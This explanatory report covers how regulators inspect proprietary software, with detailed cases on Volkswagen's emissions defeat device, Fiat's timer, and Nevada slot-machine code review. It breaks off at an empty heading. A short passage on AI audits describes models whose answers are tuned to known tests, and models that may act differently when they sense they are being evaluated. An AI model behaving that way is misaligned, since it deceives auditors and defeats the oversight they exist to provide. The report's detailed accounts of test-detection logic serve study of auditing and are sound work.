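# Regulatory Inspection of Proprietary Software and What It Teaches About AI Model Audits

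## Source code, black-box tests and the legal routes to inspection

In a regulatory inspection of proprietary software, a public authority, or someone it relies on, examines a program whose owner keeps its inner workings secret. Such programs run car engines, slot machines, voting machines, medical devices, aircraft and trading systems. Many of these products need certification, an authority's formal approval of a particular version, before anyone may sell or use them. An examiner can run the product and measure what it does, or look inside at the program. Running the product is usually cheap and doesn't require the owner to reveal any secrets. Looking inside requires the owner's agreement, a legal power, or enough skill to do it without either.

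### One program and what an examiner can learn from it

Take the program in a petrol pump. A flow meter sends one electrical pulse for every hundredth of a litre, and the program turns pulses into a bill:

```
litres = pulses * LITRES_PER_PULSE     (set to 0.01)
price  = litres * PRICE_PER_LITRE
show(litres, price)
```

These lines are source code, the human-readable text from which programmers build the version of a program that runs. An examiner who has them can see the whole rule and check by arithmetic that 4,000 pulses make 40 litres.

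The pump does not hold its source code. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the machine-readable version, which engineers call firmware when it sits inside a device. The translation removes most of the names and comments that help human readers. Someone who copies the binary off the pump's chip finds an instruction that multiplies two stored numbers, and has to work out from the surrounding code that one of them is a count of pulses. This is slow but possible. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analyzed the engine software of diesel cars this way, without the source code, helped by technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts share online.

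LITRES_PER_PULSE is a calibration constant, an adjustable number that changes how fixed code behaves. If someone sets it to 0.0103, the pump charges for 3% more fuel than it delivers, even though the code is unchanged. An examiner who approves the code without checking the constants therefore hasn't established that the pump charges correctly. In the cars that Contag and colleagues studied, the supplier, Bosch, wrote the code for the engine controller, and the carmakers set the constants for each model. The researchers found no evidence that any carmaker wrote code for the controller.

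Suppose the pump's manufacturer wants to correct for fuel temperature and pressure, and replaces the first line with a small neural network, a program that learns its rule from examples. Its source code is a few lines that multiply the inputs by thousands of stored numbers, called weights, and add up the results. An automatic training procedure sets the weights. An engineer can explain in a manual what LITRES_PER_PULSE means, but no single weight has a meaning of that sort. Reading the source code therefore yields very little. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) points out that the code of a machine-learning system shows the learning method but not the rule learned from the data. With the weights, an examiner can run the network on any input and trace how its parts contribute to the output, but this still falls far short of reading the rule directly.

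### A hidden trigger

Say that inspectors test pumps by drawing exactly 20 litres into a certified can. A dishonest manufacturer goes back to the simple version of the program and adds two lines:

```
if litres > 20:
    litres = 20 + (litres - 20) * 1.03
```

The pump is exact up to 20 litres, but a driver who buys 40 litres pays for 40.6. The inspector uses a black-box test, which checks only a system's inputs and outputs, and the pump passes it every time, however careful the inspector is. Car regulators call the equivalent a defeat device, meaning software or hardware that weakens emission controls in normal driving, outside the conditions of the official test. Volkswagen's is the best-known example.

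An inspector could expose this pump with a different black-box test, simply by drawing 30 litres. The trigger is easy to hit because it fires on a large share of ordinary sales. A manufacturer who wants to cheat the public cannot make the trigger very rare, because the cheating would not be profitable. But someone with another aim can use a very rare trigger. An insider might write a line of code that dispenses free fuel to anyone who keys in a certain sequence of digits. Security engineers call this a back door, which Kroll and colleagues define as an unnoticed modification that makes software misbehave on special inputs known only to an attacker. They add that back doors have remained for years in commercial security products that experts had reviewed.

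Random testing has almost no chance of finding a back door. By a rough count, the pump could face 10,000 sale sizes up to 100 litres, 1,440 starting minutes in the day, and perhaps 60 whole-degree temperatures. That makes 864 million combinations, and an inspector running one test a minute would need over 1,600 years to try them all. Kroll and colleagues conclude more generally that running a program, however many times, cannot make an observer certain of what it would do in an untried situation.

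White-box inspection, the examination of a system's source code, binary or weights, helps testers choose which inputs to try. A tester who has seen the line "if litres > 20" knows to try 19.99 and 20.01 litres. Kroll and colleagues consider white-box testing the stronger method because a white-box tester can run every black-box test and can also see which inputs are likely to make a difference.

### Why reading the code can fail

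The pump's program fits on a postcard, but a premium car can contain 100 million lines of code spread over more than 70 controllers, according to an estimate cited by Contag and colleagues. A person reading one line a second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need almost fourteen years to read it all and would understand very little at that speed.

Examiners therefore lean on static analysis, the automated examination of code without running it. It is good at jobs such as finding every place where a program branches on a threshold, but it also misses flaws. Heartbleed, a security flaw in open-source software, put most internet users at risk. It came from a common programming error that nobody had tried to hide, yet it went unnoticed for two years in code anyone could read. Kroll and colleagues report that the best commercial tools, built to find exactly this class of error, missed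 it because the faulty code had a slightly different structure from the one the tools recognised.

A line of code does not always show by itself what it will do. Programs use code from libraries, and the same line can do something quite different when the library's version changes. A program that reads the clock may behave differently at noon and at midnight. An examiner who receives only the manufacturer's own files, without the libraries and settings, sees only part of the program.

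Without the compiler and settings that the manufacturer used, an examiner also cannot rebuild the binary and confirm that the source code under review produces the program in the pump. The compiler itself might be compromised, as Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker alters a compiler so that it inserts a back door whenever it compiles the login program, and inserts the same alterations whenever it compiles a new copy of the compiler. The attacker installs this compiler and then deletes the alterations from its source code. Reviewers will then find nothing wrong in the source code of either program, but the compiled login program will still have the back door.

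Inspection also has a mathematical limit. Rice's theorem holds that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Engineers can still prove things about a single program written with proof in mind. Kroll and colleagues mention aerospace software whose makers use such methods to show that it will never crash, and programming languages in which nobody can make the Heartbleed mistake. But regulators usually inspect a program after it has been written, when the manufacturer has already chosen how easy it will be to analyse.

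### Looking for mistakes and looking for fraud

Most methods of checking software were developed to find honest mistakes, and some of their logic fails when the manufacturer is hiding something. Suppose a fault makes the pump misread 1% of sales at random. A run of 300 random test sales would come out clean only about one time in twenty, so 300 clean sales are good evidence that the fault is rarer than 1%. Against the hidden trigger, 300 clean sales of 20 litres are evidence only about sales of 20 litres. The statistics work only if the fault is unrelated to the test conditions, and the manufacturer has designed the trigger to depend on them.

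Contag and colleagues note that regulators standardise and publish emission tests so that an independent party can run them transparently and fairly, but that manufacturers can also learn from the published tests exactly what their software would need to recognise. A regulator can vary the test or keep it secret, though this is somewhat less fair to honest manufacturers, who want to know in advance what they must pass.

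An examiner looking for mistakes compares the program with its specification, the written statement of what it should do, and can expect help from the manufacturer's staff and documents. An examiner looking for fraud has to search for behaviour that no specification mentions, especially any input the program could use to tell a test from ordinary use. Staff, documents and comments in the code may all mislead. Fraudulent code can also be written to look harmless. The Underhanded C Contest, a yearly competition that Kroll and colleagues cite, invites entrants to write code that miscounts votes or skims money from transactions and still passes inspection by other programmers.

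Even when the examiner finds a suspicious line of code, its purpose may be unclear. For example, "if litres > 20" might be an honest correction for a flow meter that reads low on long runs. A black-box test gives even less evidence of purpose, since it shows that the program treated two inputs differently but very little about why. Investigators often need evidence from outside the program, such as emails or engineering records, to prove fraud.

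### Why owners refuse

US law protects information as a trade secret if the public does not have it, its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential, and it has economic value because others lack it. Software can meet all of these conditions, and disclosing it to the wrong person can end the protection. Owners fear that competitors will copy their software, but there are also less self-interested reasons for secrecy. Kroll and colleagues mention the private data behind credit decisions, and the rules for choosing tax audits or airport searches, which would no longer work if tax cheats and terrorists could read them.

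Some critics of disclosure go further and argue that regulators should not want the code at all. Josh New (2018), in an opinion piece for the news site TechCrunch, opposed compulsory disclosure of AI source code, arguing that the law should hold companies accountable for outcomes rather than regulate their inner workings. Google made a similar argument in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call that claim unsubstantiated.

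The critics are right that source code reveals little about a machine-learning system. But their argument does not apply to the weights, and it does not show that testing inputs and outputs is enough. Rebecca Wexler, a legal scholar writing for the Marshall Project, a criminal-justice news outlet, points out, for example, that the US Environmental Protection Agency did not catch Volkswagen by measuring outcomes in the laboratory. New's approach looks sound where an authority can measure outcomes in everyday use, but weak where it can measure them only in a test that the company knows in advance. Much of the case for secrecy is an argument against publishing the code, and it has less force against an examiner who reads the code in private and must keep it confidential.

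### Six routes to access

An examiner can get inside a secret program by one of six routes.

- Condition of a licence or sale. The authority, or a public buyer, keeps the product off the market until the manufacturer hands over what the examiner needs. Gambling regulators do this with slot machines.
- Power to withdraw approval. An authority that has certified a product can threaten to cancel the certification. The threat carries weight only if the authority can manage without the product, which is harder with voting machines a month before an election than with one model of car.
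- Subpoena or search. Investigators demand material under legal compulsion or seize it under a warrant. They usually need some ground for suspicion first, so this route tends to open late.
- Court order. A judge in a lawsuit or criminal trial orders one side to show its code to the other, commonly under a protective order, which lets named people examine confidential material under set restrictions.
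- Consent. The owner agrees, and also decides how much the examiner sees.
- Reverse engineering without consent. The examiner works out how the program functions from the product itself.

Judges can also refuse access to source code. According to a guest post for CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, most criminal defendants appear to have been denied the source code of programs that produced evidence against them. This is uncertain because research on the question relies on case studies and on trials that drew press attention.

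In principle, reverse engineering is the only route that needs nobody's permission. The U.S. Code (2021) expressly excludes it from the "improper means" of acquiring a trade secret, which include theft, bribery and espionage. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* quotes a statement from the 1996 Congressional Record that reverse engineering is not improper if the person gained access lawfully and infringes no copyright or patent. The manual also states that defendants cannot defend themselves by arguing that someone could have reverse-engineered the secret, because liability depends on how they actually obtained it.

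The Daily Journal's *Is Reverse Engineering Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* compares two US rulings on whether a contract can make reverse engineering an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. A Texas court held in 2019 that reverse engineering is a proper means only if nothing, including a contract, prohibits it. A California court held that private parties may not expand the statutory definition of improper means to include it. A manufacturer's licence terms might therefore stop an outside examiner in one state but not in another. Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* lists the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (a US anti-hacking statute), copyright and websites' terms of service as reasons researchers abandon audits or never begin them.

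### Two questions for every case

How inspectors gained access to software does not reliably predict what they caught or missed. Anyone could read the code that contained Heartbleed, but nobody noticed the flaw for two years. Contag and colleagues found deliberate evasion in the software of two carmakers without a subpoena or Bosch's permission. The record of such cases also overrepresents successful inspections, because concealment that is never discovered cannot be studied.

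Audits of AI models raise the same questions, except that weights take the place of most of the code. Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which auditors can only query a model, from white-box access to its weights and internal computations. They also describe outside-the-box access, meaning information about how the developer built the model, such as training data and internal test results. There are intermediate forms of access between black-box and white-box. One lets auditors run any analysis they like on the weights without being able to copy them, which partly addresses the owner's worry about theft. At the start of 2024, as far as was publicly known, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models relied on consent and had received little beyond black-box access.

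AI models can also have a counterpart to the hidden trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Some models may behave differently under test without the developer's help, because a model can pick up signs that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Somebody had to write the line of code that separated a test from a sale in the petrol pump, but a neural network can learn that distinction in training, with no such line for an examiner to find and possibly without anyone having intended it.

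## Volkswagen's engine software and the emissions tests it passed

Volkswagen's diesel cars worked like the dishonest petrol pump, except that their trigger was a pattern of driving instead of a quantity of fuel. The company sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The affected cars, from model years 2009 to 2016, met the limits for nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, in the laboratory. In normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

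### What the regulators had seen

A carmaker cannot sell a car in the United States without a certificate of conformity from the EPA, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own approval for California. According to Volkswagen's plea agreement with the Justice Department, a manufacturer applying to the EPA had to run the published test procedures, submit the results, describe the engine and its emission controls in writing, and justify each "auxiliary emission control device". US law defines this as any element of design that senses temperature, vehicle speed, engine speed or any other parameter in order to alter how the emission controls work. Such a device can be legal, for example if it prevents engine damage. If it weakens the controls in normal driving and no exception applies, it is a defeat device, and the EPA will not certify the car.

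That list does not include source code or firmware. The regulators had measurements from a test whose every detail was public, and Volkswagen's own account of what its software did, which left out the cheating. IAV, a Berlin engineering firm half owned by Volkswagen, helped design the software. IAV's plea agreement with the Justice Department reproduces a statement vouching for the emission controls, which a Volkswagen representative signed with each application. The EPA and CARB relied on these applications when they approved the cars.

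### From road measurements to an admission

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, raised questions about the on-road emissions of Volkswagen's diesels. They found increased nitrogen oxide emissions from both older cars, which trapped the gases in a catalyst, and newer ones, which neutralised them with urea, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) then ran its own tests.

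The gap between laboratory and road emissions showed that something was wrong, but the cause could have been a faulty part. The EPA and CARB demanded an explanation and threatened to withhold approval of the 2016 diesel models until they got one. The agencies needed no warrant to do this, and Volkswagen could not sell the cars without approval. Volkswagen admitted the defeat device to staff of both agencies on 3 September 2015, the date given in CARB's letter to the company (CARB, 2015). It disclosed that three generations of cars had a second calibration, a separate set of constants meant to run only during certification tests. The EPA issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September, covering four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015.

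CARB then tested Volkswagen's larger 3-litre engines, adding a new screening test to the standard ones. By 2 November, results from an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg had led it to allege defeat devices in model years 2014 to 2016. Company officials soon told the agencies that the problem went back to 2009 in all the 3-litre engines, according to a later CARB statement. CARB explains in *Air Resources Board orders Volkswagen, Audi & Porsche to draft recall plan* that it ordered the plan because Audi had admitted to three auxiliary devices that it had never disclosed. These engines had passed the standard tests for years, but CARB had grounds to accuse the company within two months of going beyond those tests.

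Until then, the evidence had come from exhaust measurements and the company's own admissions. The internal history came out later, through the criminal cases.

### Why the engineers wanted two modes

It is hard to reduce nitrogen oxides in a diesel engine without making something else worse. One method, exhaust gas recirculation, feeds part of the exhaust back into the engine. This lowers the flame temperature, which reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot. A filter traps the soot, and the engine has to burn the filter clean roughly every 500 kilometres. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general, who alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, when the standard required 120,000.

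The Justice Department's agreement with IAV traces the cheating to 2006, when supervisors at Volkswagen realised that they could not design a diesel that met the stricter US limits due in 2007 and that enough Americans would buy. That November a Volkswagen employee asked an IAV engineer for help, and on 10 November the engineer prepared documentation for a change to an existing "acoustic function". Engineers from both firms tested the software in cars in California, and one of them emailed a manager in Germany about its faults. In 2008 an IAV manager took a detailed summary to a Volkswagen manager, who approved the software's use. The participants also called the function "switch logic" and "cycle beating".

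### The acoustic condition

Contag and colleagues describe a defeat device as having two parts. One monitors whether the observed conditions rule out a test, and the other changes the engine's behaviour when they do. Until then, the software treats the car as being tested. If it mistakes an ordinary trip for a test, the car's emissions stay low, so the error doesn't reveal the device.

General Motors had used this principle in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Regulators tested cars with the air conditioning off. When it was on, the engine controller enriched the fuel mixture, which fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide above the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars. Regulators therefore knew, twenty years before Volkswagen's admission, that an engine controller could distinguish test conditions from normal driving and pollute more outside the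 test.

The monitor in Volkswagen's cars has the German name *kundenspezifische Akustikbedingung*, or "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being the carmaker. Its result is a single variable, which is 1 when the software treats the drive as a test and 0 in normal driving. The variable becomes 1 if five conditions hold together:

- coolant temperature between −50 and 140 °C
- fuel temperature in the same range
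- oil temperature in the same range
- air pressure of at least 795 hectopascals, which is roughly the pressure at 2,000 metres above sea level
- the engine is just starting.

Nearly every start met these conditions, so the cars began most trips in clean mode. Four events could cancel it. One was a set time passing after the driver first pressed the accelerator beyond a threshold, and another was the engine completing a set number of revolutions. The software had logic for a third, but nothing ever triggered it. The fourth was based on a comparison of the drive with the official tests, and it first appears in firmware dated May 2007, six months after the IAV engineer's document.

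An official test prescribes the car's speed second by second, and so it also fixes how far the car should have travelled at each moment. On a dynamometer, the rollers on which the laboratory runs a car, the wheels turn and the software counts distance although the car stands still. For each test that it covers, the software stores two curves, one for the shortest and one for the longest distance consistent with that test at a given time. Leaving out the simpler cancelling conditions, the logic is as follows:

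```
at engine start:
    if the five conditions hold: test = 1
while driving:
    for each stored profile:
        if distance < lower(time) or distance > upper(time):
            ruled_out[profile] = true     (stays true)
    if every profile is ruled out: test = 0
```

Suppose a car stores only two profiles, a city test and a motorway test. A commuter drives through town at 30 km/h for four minutes, then joins a motorway and drives at 120 km/h. The limits in this table are invented for illustration.

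| Time | Distance driven | City test allows | Motorway test allows | Not yet ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 km | 1 to 3 km | 1.5 to 5 km | both |
| 6 minutes | 6 km | 2.5 to 4.5 km | 4 to 8 km | motorway test |
| 10 minutes | 14 km | 5 to 7 km | 9 to 13 km | neither |

Before the tenth minute, the commuter's distance falls outside the last remaining profile. The variable drops to 0, and the engine runs on its road settings for the rest of the trip, even if the commuter slows down again, because the software never reinstates a profile it has ruled out. A traffic jam would also have ruled out the profiles, by taking the distance below their lower curves. If a technician runs the same car through the city test on rollers, the distance stays between that test's two curves to the end, and the variable stays at 1.

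When the variable changes, the controller switches from one set of constants to another. In the earliest documents that Contag and colleagues examined, from 2005, the condition affected fuel injection and, in one case, the fuel rail. By 2009 it also affected air supply, the particulate filter and several other systems. The number of profiles grew from none in 2005 to five in 2007, seven in early 2009 and ten in firmware for a Passat released in December 2014.

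### The steering wheel

Some of the profiles in the 2014 firmware were loose. One was wide enough to match ten different official tests, so it would also match some ordinary journeys. For the loose profiles, Volkswagen added a steering check, since a car on a dynamometer doesn't turn corners. If the steering wheel stays more than 20 degrees from its neutral position for over a second, the software rules the profile out.

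According to DieselNet's summary of the criminal case, Volkswagen's engineers came to believe in 2012 that cars were breaking down because they spent too much time in test mode, which put stress on the exhaust system. They explained the defeat device to two superiors, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014, to reduce the time spent in test mode, the engineers activated the steering check and made the cars start in road mode, switching to test mode only when the software recognised a test. Contag and colleagues, who had no documentation for the improved version, confirm the steering check from the firmware but describe cars that start in test mode. Their description of the starting conditions comes from an earlier version, which would explain the difference.

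In his conference talk *Software Defined Emissions*, the software engineer Felix Domke reached a similar conclusion from public material. A December 2014 recall notice told workshops to install new engine software and described the update as an improvement to emissions. Domke compared the old and new versions, which he found on a firmware disc from Volkswagen's website, and discovered the steering check in the new one. His explanation was that cars were in test mode too often, which clogged their filters. He called this a little speculative, but it agrees with the account in the criminal case. The EPA was already asking Volkswagen about its emissions when the notice went out, so the company used a recall to distribute a better defeat device while under investigation for the first one.

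### Reading hundreds of engine programs

Contag and colleagues could not check every firmware version by hand to see how widespread the device was, so they wrote CurveDiff. This static analysis tool works on a firmware image (a copy of the binary from an engine controller) without source code or documentation. Bosch's controllers have a standard routine for reading a value off a stored curve. CurveDiff finds every use of the routine, picks out pairs that read two different curves at the same moment, and checks whether the program uses the two results as the lower and upper limits for a third value. It then extracts the curves and compares them with the published test cycles, converted from speed into distance.

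The researchers ran CurveDiff on 963 images. Of these, 20 exceeded the seven-minute limit and 19 failed to load, leaving 924 (the paper's introduction gives 926). The tool found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, or 44%. At least one profile was active in 333 of the 406. In the other 73, the constants disabled every profile, so the code was present but could not match any test. A typical analysis took under two minutes, which the researchers said was at least a hundred times faster than a dynamometer test.

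Finding the curves doesn't prove that they affected emissions. The team automatically checked one effect, on exhaust gas recirculation. The condition could influence recirculation in at least 268 of the 406 images, and in 247 of those the constants made a difference. Images with matching curves date from as late as October 2016, a year after Volkswagen's admission, although the researchers caution that other conditions may affect whether a device operates.

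Neither Bosch nor a carmaker handed over the material on request. Most of the firmware images came from a Volkswagen website where repair shops can download official firmware. The rest came from the same car-tuning enthusiasts as the Bosch documents, who also trade files that label the calibration constants. "We found evidence of the fraud right there in public view," Kirill Levchenko, who led the work in San Diego, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017). Domke extracted the firmware from a controller himself. The chip blocks access to its stored program, but when he lowered the memory's supply voltage to the right level, it started up unprotected about one time in ten. He then drove his own Volkswagen through the test cycle while recording data from the controller, and confirmed that the function was there.

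The team could not completely rule out that the leaked documents were forged. All the Bosch documents carried the company's copyright notice and showed no sign of alteration. The researchers checked that key parts of the documents, including the acoustic condition, matched the firmware code, and that each label file belonged to the image they used it with. For the tuners' Volkswagen images, they required a street release certificate, which gave the date and model. These checks seem adequate for the main finding, since a forger would have had to alter the documents and the firmware consistently. The evidence matching images to car models is weaker because it comes from spare-parts websites that do not guarantee their data.

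The researchers built CurveDiff after studying Volkswagen's device, and it finds devices of that design. They acknowledge that a manufacturer could match a test on speed or torque instead of distance, spread the logic over several functions, or use temperature or a simple timer. A manufacturer could also over-inflate the tyres for the test, which would leave no trace in the software. The lack of a detection in 518 images therefore rules out only Volkswagen's kind of device.

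### The timer in the Fiat 500X

Contag and colleagues found a different design in the Fiat 500X, a small diesel sport-utility vehicle sold in Europe. On 2 February 2016, Fiat Chrysler denied in a press release that its diesels could detect a laboratory test or run their emission controls only during one. A week later, Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, alleged that the 500X exceeded emission limits. The researchers bought a firmware image from a tuning site and searched it for the acoustic condition but did not find it.

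The researchers found two sets of rules in Fiat Chrysler's engine software for cleaning the catalyst that stores nitrogen oxides. The catalyst fills up within 30 to 300 seconds, and the engine then has to purge it by burning extra fuel for a few seconds. The first set of rules operates until 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after the engine starts or until the engine has burned 1.3 litres of fuel, whichever comes first. The second set then takes over and purges the catalyst less often, which saves fuel but releases more nitrogen oxides. Standard emission tests last about as long as the 1,600-second limit. The researchers concluded that this amounts to a defeat device, and their findings agreed with test results from Germany's vehicle authority. Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged a defeat device when they published.

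A laboratory could expose a timer in the engine software by running the engine for half an hour before measuring emissions, but CurveDiff could not detect one because it was built to look for curves.

### What Bosch wrote

Contag and colleagues see strong evidence that Bosch, which also supplied the Fiat's controller, created both defeat devices and that the carmakers then enabled them. Bosch's own documentation describes all the code they analysed and names the carmakers as the intended customers. For Volkswagen, the IAV agreement also describes the carmaker's request and the design document from IAV, its engineering partner. Together, this evidence suggests that Volkswagen and IAV specified the function and Bosch built it into the controller. The code can't show how much Bosch's staff understood about the function's purpose.

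### Would the source code have given it away?

Even if the EPA had demanded the source code, it might not have caught Volkswagen years earlier. The logic diagram of the acoustic condition is on page 3,102 of an 8,771-page Bosch document, and the equivalent document for the Fiat runs to 12,547 pages. A reviewer who reached that page would have found the name plausible, since carmakers do adjust fuel injection to make diesels quieter, and early versions of the condition acted mainly on injection.

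The source code also leaves out the incriminating curves, which are calibration constants. Only someone who had the constants too, and thought to plot them next to the official test cycles, would have seen that they matched.

CurveDiff ignores names, so calling the function an acoustic condition does not hide a program that compares a drive with the EPA's test. Any regulator with the firmware and its constants could have run such a search, and the Cadillac case had given regulators a reason to look for test detection since 1995. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and it is hard to say how well they would have done otherwise. The method also needs stored curves to find, which an AI model that recognises tests would not have.

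With access to the software, the EPA could have questioned the function without having to prove that it was meant to cheat, which would have been difficult. The function sensed temperature, time and distance and used them to alter the emission controls, which fits the legal definition of an auxiliary emission control device almost word for word. Volkswagen had to disclose and justify every such device. An examiner could have compared the list in the application with the program, found that this one was missing, and asked about it without accusing anyone of fraud.

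Source code alone would probably not have exposed the defeat device. An examiner who had the firmware with its constants and was looking specifically for test detection would probably have found it. Comparing the software in customers' cars with the approved version would not have helped, because the approved version also contained the device. Driving on an ordinary road, in a pattern the software did not recognize as a test, raised suspicion without requiring access to the software.

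### Tests and penalties after 2015

The US agencies responded mainly by making their tests less predictable. According to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*, the EPA wrote to carmakers that it was adding evaluations for defeat devices to the confirmatory tests it runs to check their results. CARB sent carmakers a notice of enhanced testing for modern diesel cars. The European Union added on-road tests and required carmakers to disclose their auxiliary emission strategies.

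Volkswagen's diesels were not the only ones that emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. Domke showed results from transport-ministry tests of many diesel models, all of which stayed within the limit in the laboratory, while some exceeded it by a factor of ten or more on the road. Part of such a gap can be legitimate, because exhaust gas recirculation works poorly under hard acceleration and engineers have to turn it down. On-road tests reveal the gap whatever its cause, and they follow no fixed speed profile that software could store and recognize. Disclosure rules are weaker against fraud, since the United States already had one and Volkswagen evaded it by leaving the defeat device out of its disclosures.

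Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, and US prosecutors indicted six of its executives and employees. The EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* lists an earlier settlement, from June 2016, in which the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to resolve claims over the 2-litre cars. CARB rejected Volkswagen's first recall plan for the 2-litre engines, and the agencies did not approve a remedy for the newest of them until January 2017, sixteen months after Volkswagen's admission.

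The plea agreements also created a new kind of access by requiring Volkswagen to accept an independent monitor for three years and IAV to accept one for two. IAV's monitor could ask for any relevant documents, records, facilities and employees, and had to report any defeat device discovered in a customer's vehicles that was still in use. The monitor's task, however, was to assess IAV's compliance programme, and the agreement allowed the monitor to rely on IAV's own audits and kept the reports confidential.

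## Slot machines: code review as a condition of the licence

The EPA could keep a diesel car off the American market, but it never asked to see the software. Gambling regulators have the same power over slot machines, and they use it to get the code read. In Nevada, someone outside the manufacturer reviews a machine's source code, at the manufacturer's expense, before the state approves the machine. People have still managed to rig machines and lottery computers, mostly using methods that a review of the submitted code doesn't cover.

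### No approval, no sale

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) bars manufacturers from distributing a gaming device in the state, and casinos from offering it for play, until the state has approved it or the Board's Chair has ordered a field test. Only a licensed manufacturer can apply for approval. The state can also investigate whether outside contractors who write the code are suitable. If it finds a contractor unsuitable, it will not approve new machines that contain the contractor's code, and it can withdraw earlier approvals.

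A manufacturer that refuses to show its code cannot sell slot machines in Nevada. The reviewers must keep everything they receive confidential and control who has access to it.

The review also centres on only part of the machine's software, which the regulation calls the control program. This is the software that decides whether a wager wins, and it includes the random number generator, the rules that turn random numbers into symbols, the payment of winnings and the machine's accounts. It excludes graphics and sound unless a player needs them to understand the game.

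### A submission from start to finish

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) describes the usual process. The manufacturer first takes the finished machine to an independent testing laboratory, a private company registered with the Board. The laboratory reviews the source code and tests the software that will go into casinos. It must attest that the code it reviewed produced software materially identical to the software it tested. It also records a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that almost any change to the file would alter, so that inspectors can later check machines on the casino floor. The laboratory signs its statement of compliance under penalty of perjury.

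The manufacturer then sends its application to the Board's Technology Division, with a deposit of at least $13,000 towards fees of $200 an hour. The application must contain:

- a report that goes through the regulations and technical standards one at a time and explains how the machine meets each
- a full description of how the machine and each control program work, in both technical and lay language, signed under penalty of perjury
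- the mathematics behind every payout table
- images of the reels, rules and help screens
- the numbers of the laboratory's certification reports.

Source code isn't on the list, although the manufacturer must add any programming that the Board needs to evaluate the machine. The division's staff check that the application is complete and that a laboratory has certified the machine properly, so in an ordinary case the laboratory's employees read the code. But the Board can also demand two working machines, take them apart and destroy electronic components, all at the manufacturer's expense.

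The machine then goes through a field test of up to 180 days in a licensed casino, during which neither the casino nor the manufacturer may play it. The Board doesn't require the test if a jurisdiction with similar standards has approved the machine and at least ten of them have been in public use there for 30 days.

The Board's staff also write their own explanation of how the machine works and send it to the manufacturer, which has 15 business days to correct it or certify under penalty of perjury that it is accurate. A manufacturer that has concealed a feature must therefore disclose it or commit a crime. This deters concealment but doesn't detect it, and Volkswagen hid its emissions software even though its representatives had signed statements. Once the manufacturer has certified the explanation, in most cases the Chair approves the machine without a vote of the full Board.

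Under a recent Nevada programme called New Innovation Beta, the Board can let the public play a new machine for up to 270 days before any laboratory has certified it, as long as the casino tells players. The machine still needs a laboratory's certificate before final approval.

### Checking the payout

A Nevada slot machine must have a theoretical payback of at least 75% of the money wagered on every bet it offers. The manufacturer has to demonstrate this mathematically, and the calculation is simple. For example, a hypothetical machine with three reels of 20 stops each has 8,000 equally likely combinations. Each reel has one seven, three bells, five plums, seven cherries and four blanks, and a player wins with three of a kind.

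| Result | Combinations | Prize for a one-coin bet | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sevens | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Three bells | 27 | 50 | 1,350 |
| Three plums | 125 | 20 | 2,500 |
| Three cherries | 343 | 7 | 2,401 |

If every combination came up once, players would bet 8,000 coins and win 7,251, so the machine pays back 90.6%. The code review is needed to confirm that the program gives every stop the same chance.

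A slot machine can have a correct payout percentage and still mislead players. In 1989 Nevada ordered changes to nearly 10% of its 122,000 slot machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*. Their computers put jackpot symbols on the pay line much more often than chance would, so that players thought they had just missed a jackpot. The machines paid out no more often than others. Other manufacturers admitted at a hearing that almost all machines deceived players to some degree.

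### Checking the random numbers

Most slot machines get their random numbers from a formula, and the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require a statistical test of the results. The chi-squared test compares how often each outcome came up with how often it should have. At Nevada's 95% confidence level, a fair machine would fail about one test in twenty.

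The test measures how often each number comes up, and a generator can pass it while being predictable. Suppose a toy generator multiplies its last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 0, it produces 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, and then 0 again. Each number comes up exactly once in every cycle, so the generator passes a frequency test, but anyone who knows the formula can predict that 4 will follow 13. Real generators have far longer cycles, but if the formula is simple enough, someone who knows it can work out the generator's position from a series of results.

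Nevada's older rules make this harder but don't prevent it. A software generator may not start from the same value each time or draw numbers in advance for future games. It must also produce at least 100 numbers a second on average, even between games. A cheat who knows the sequence therefore has to press the button within about a hundredth of a second of the right moment.

For machines approved from 1 January 2027, Nevada requires a cryptographically secure random number generator, whose output is hard to predict even for someone who has learned its internal state. Ontario made a similar rule for new programs submitted after 1 July 2020.

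### What a modification triggers

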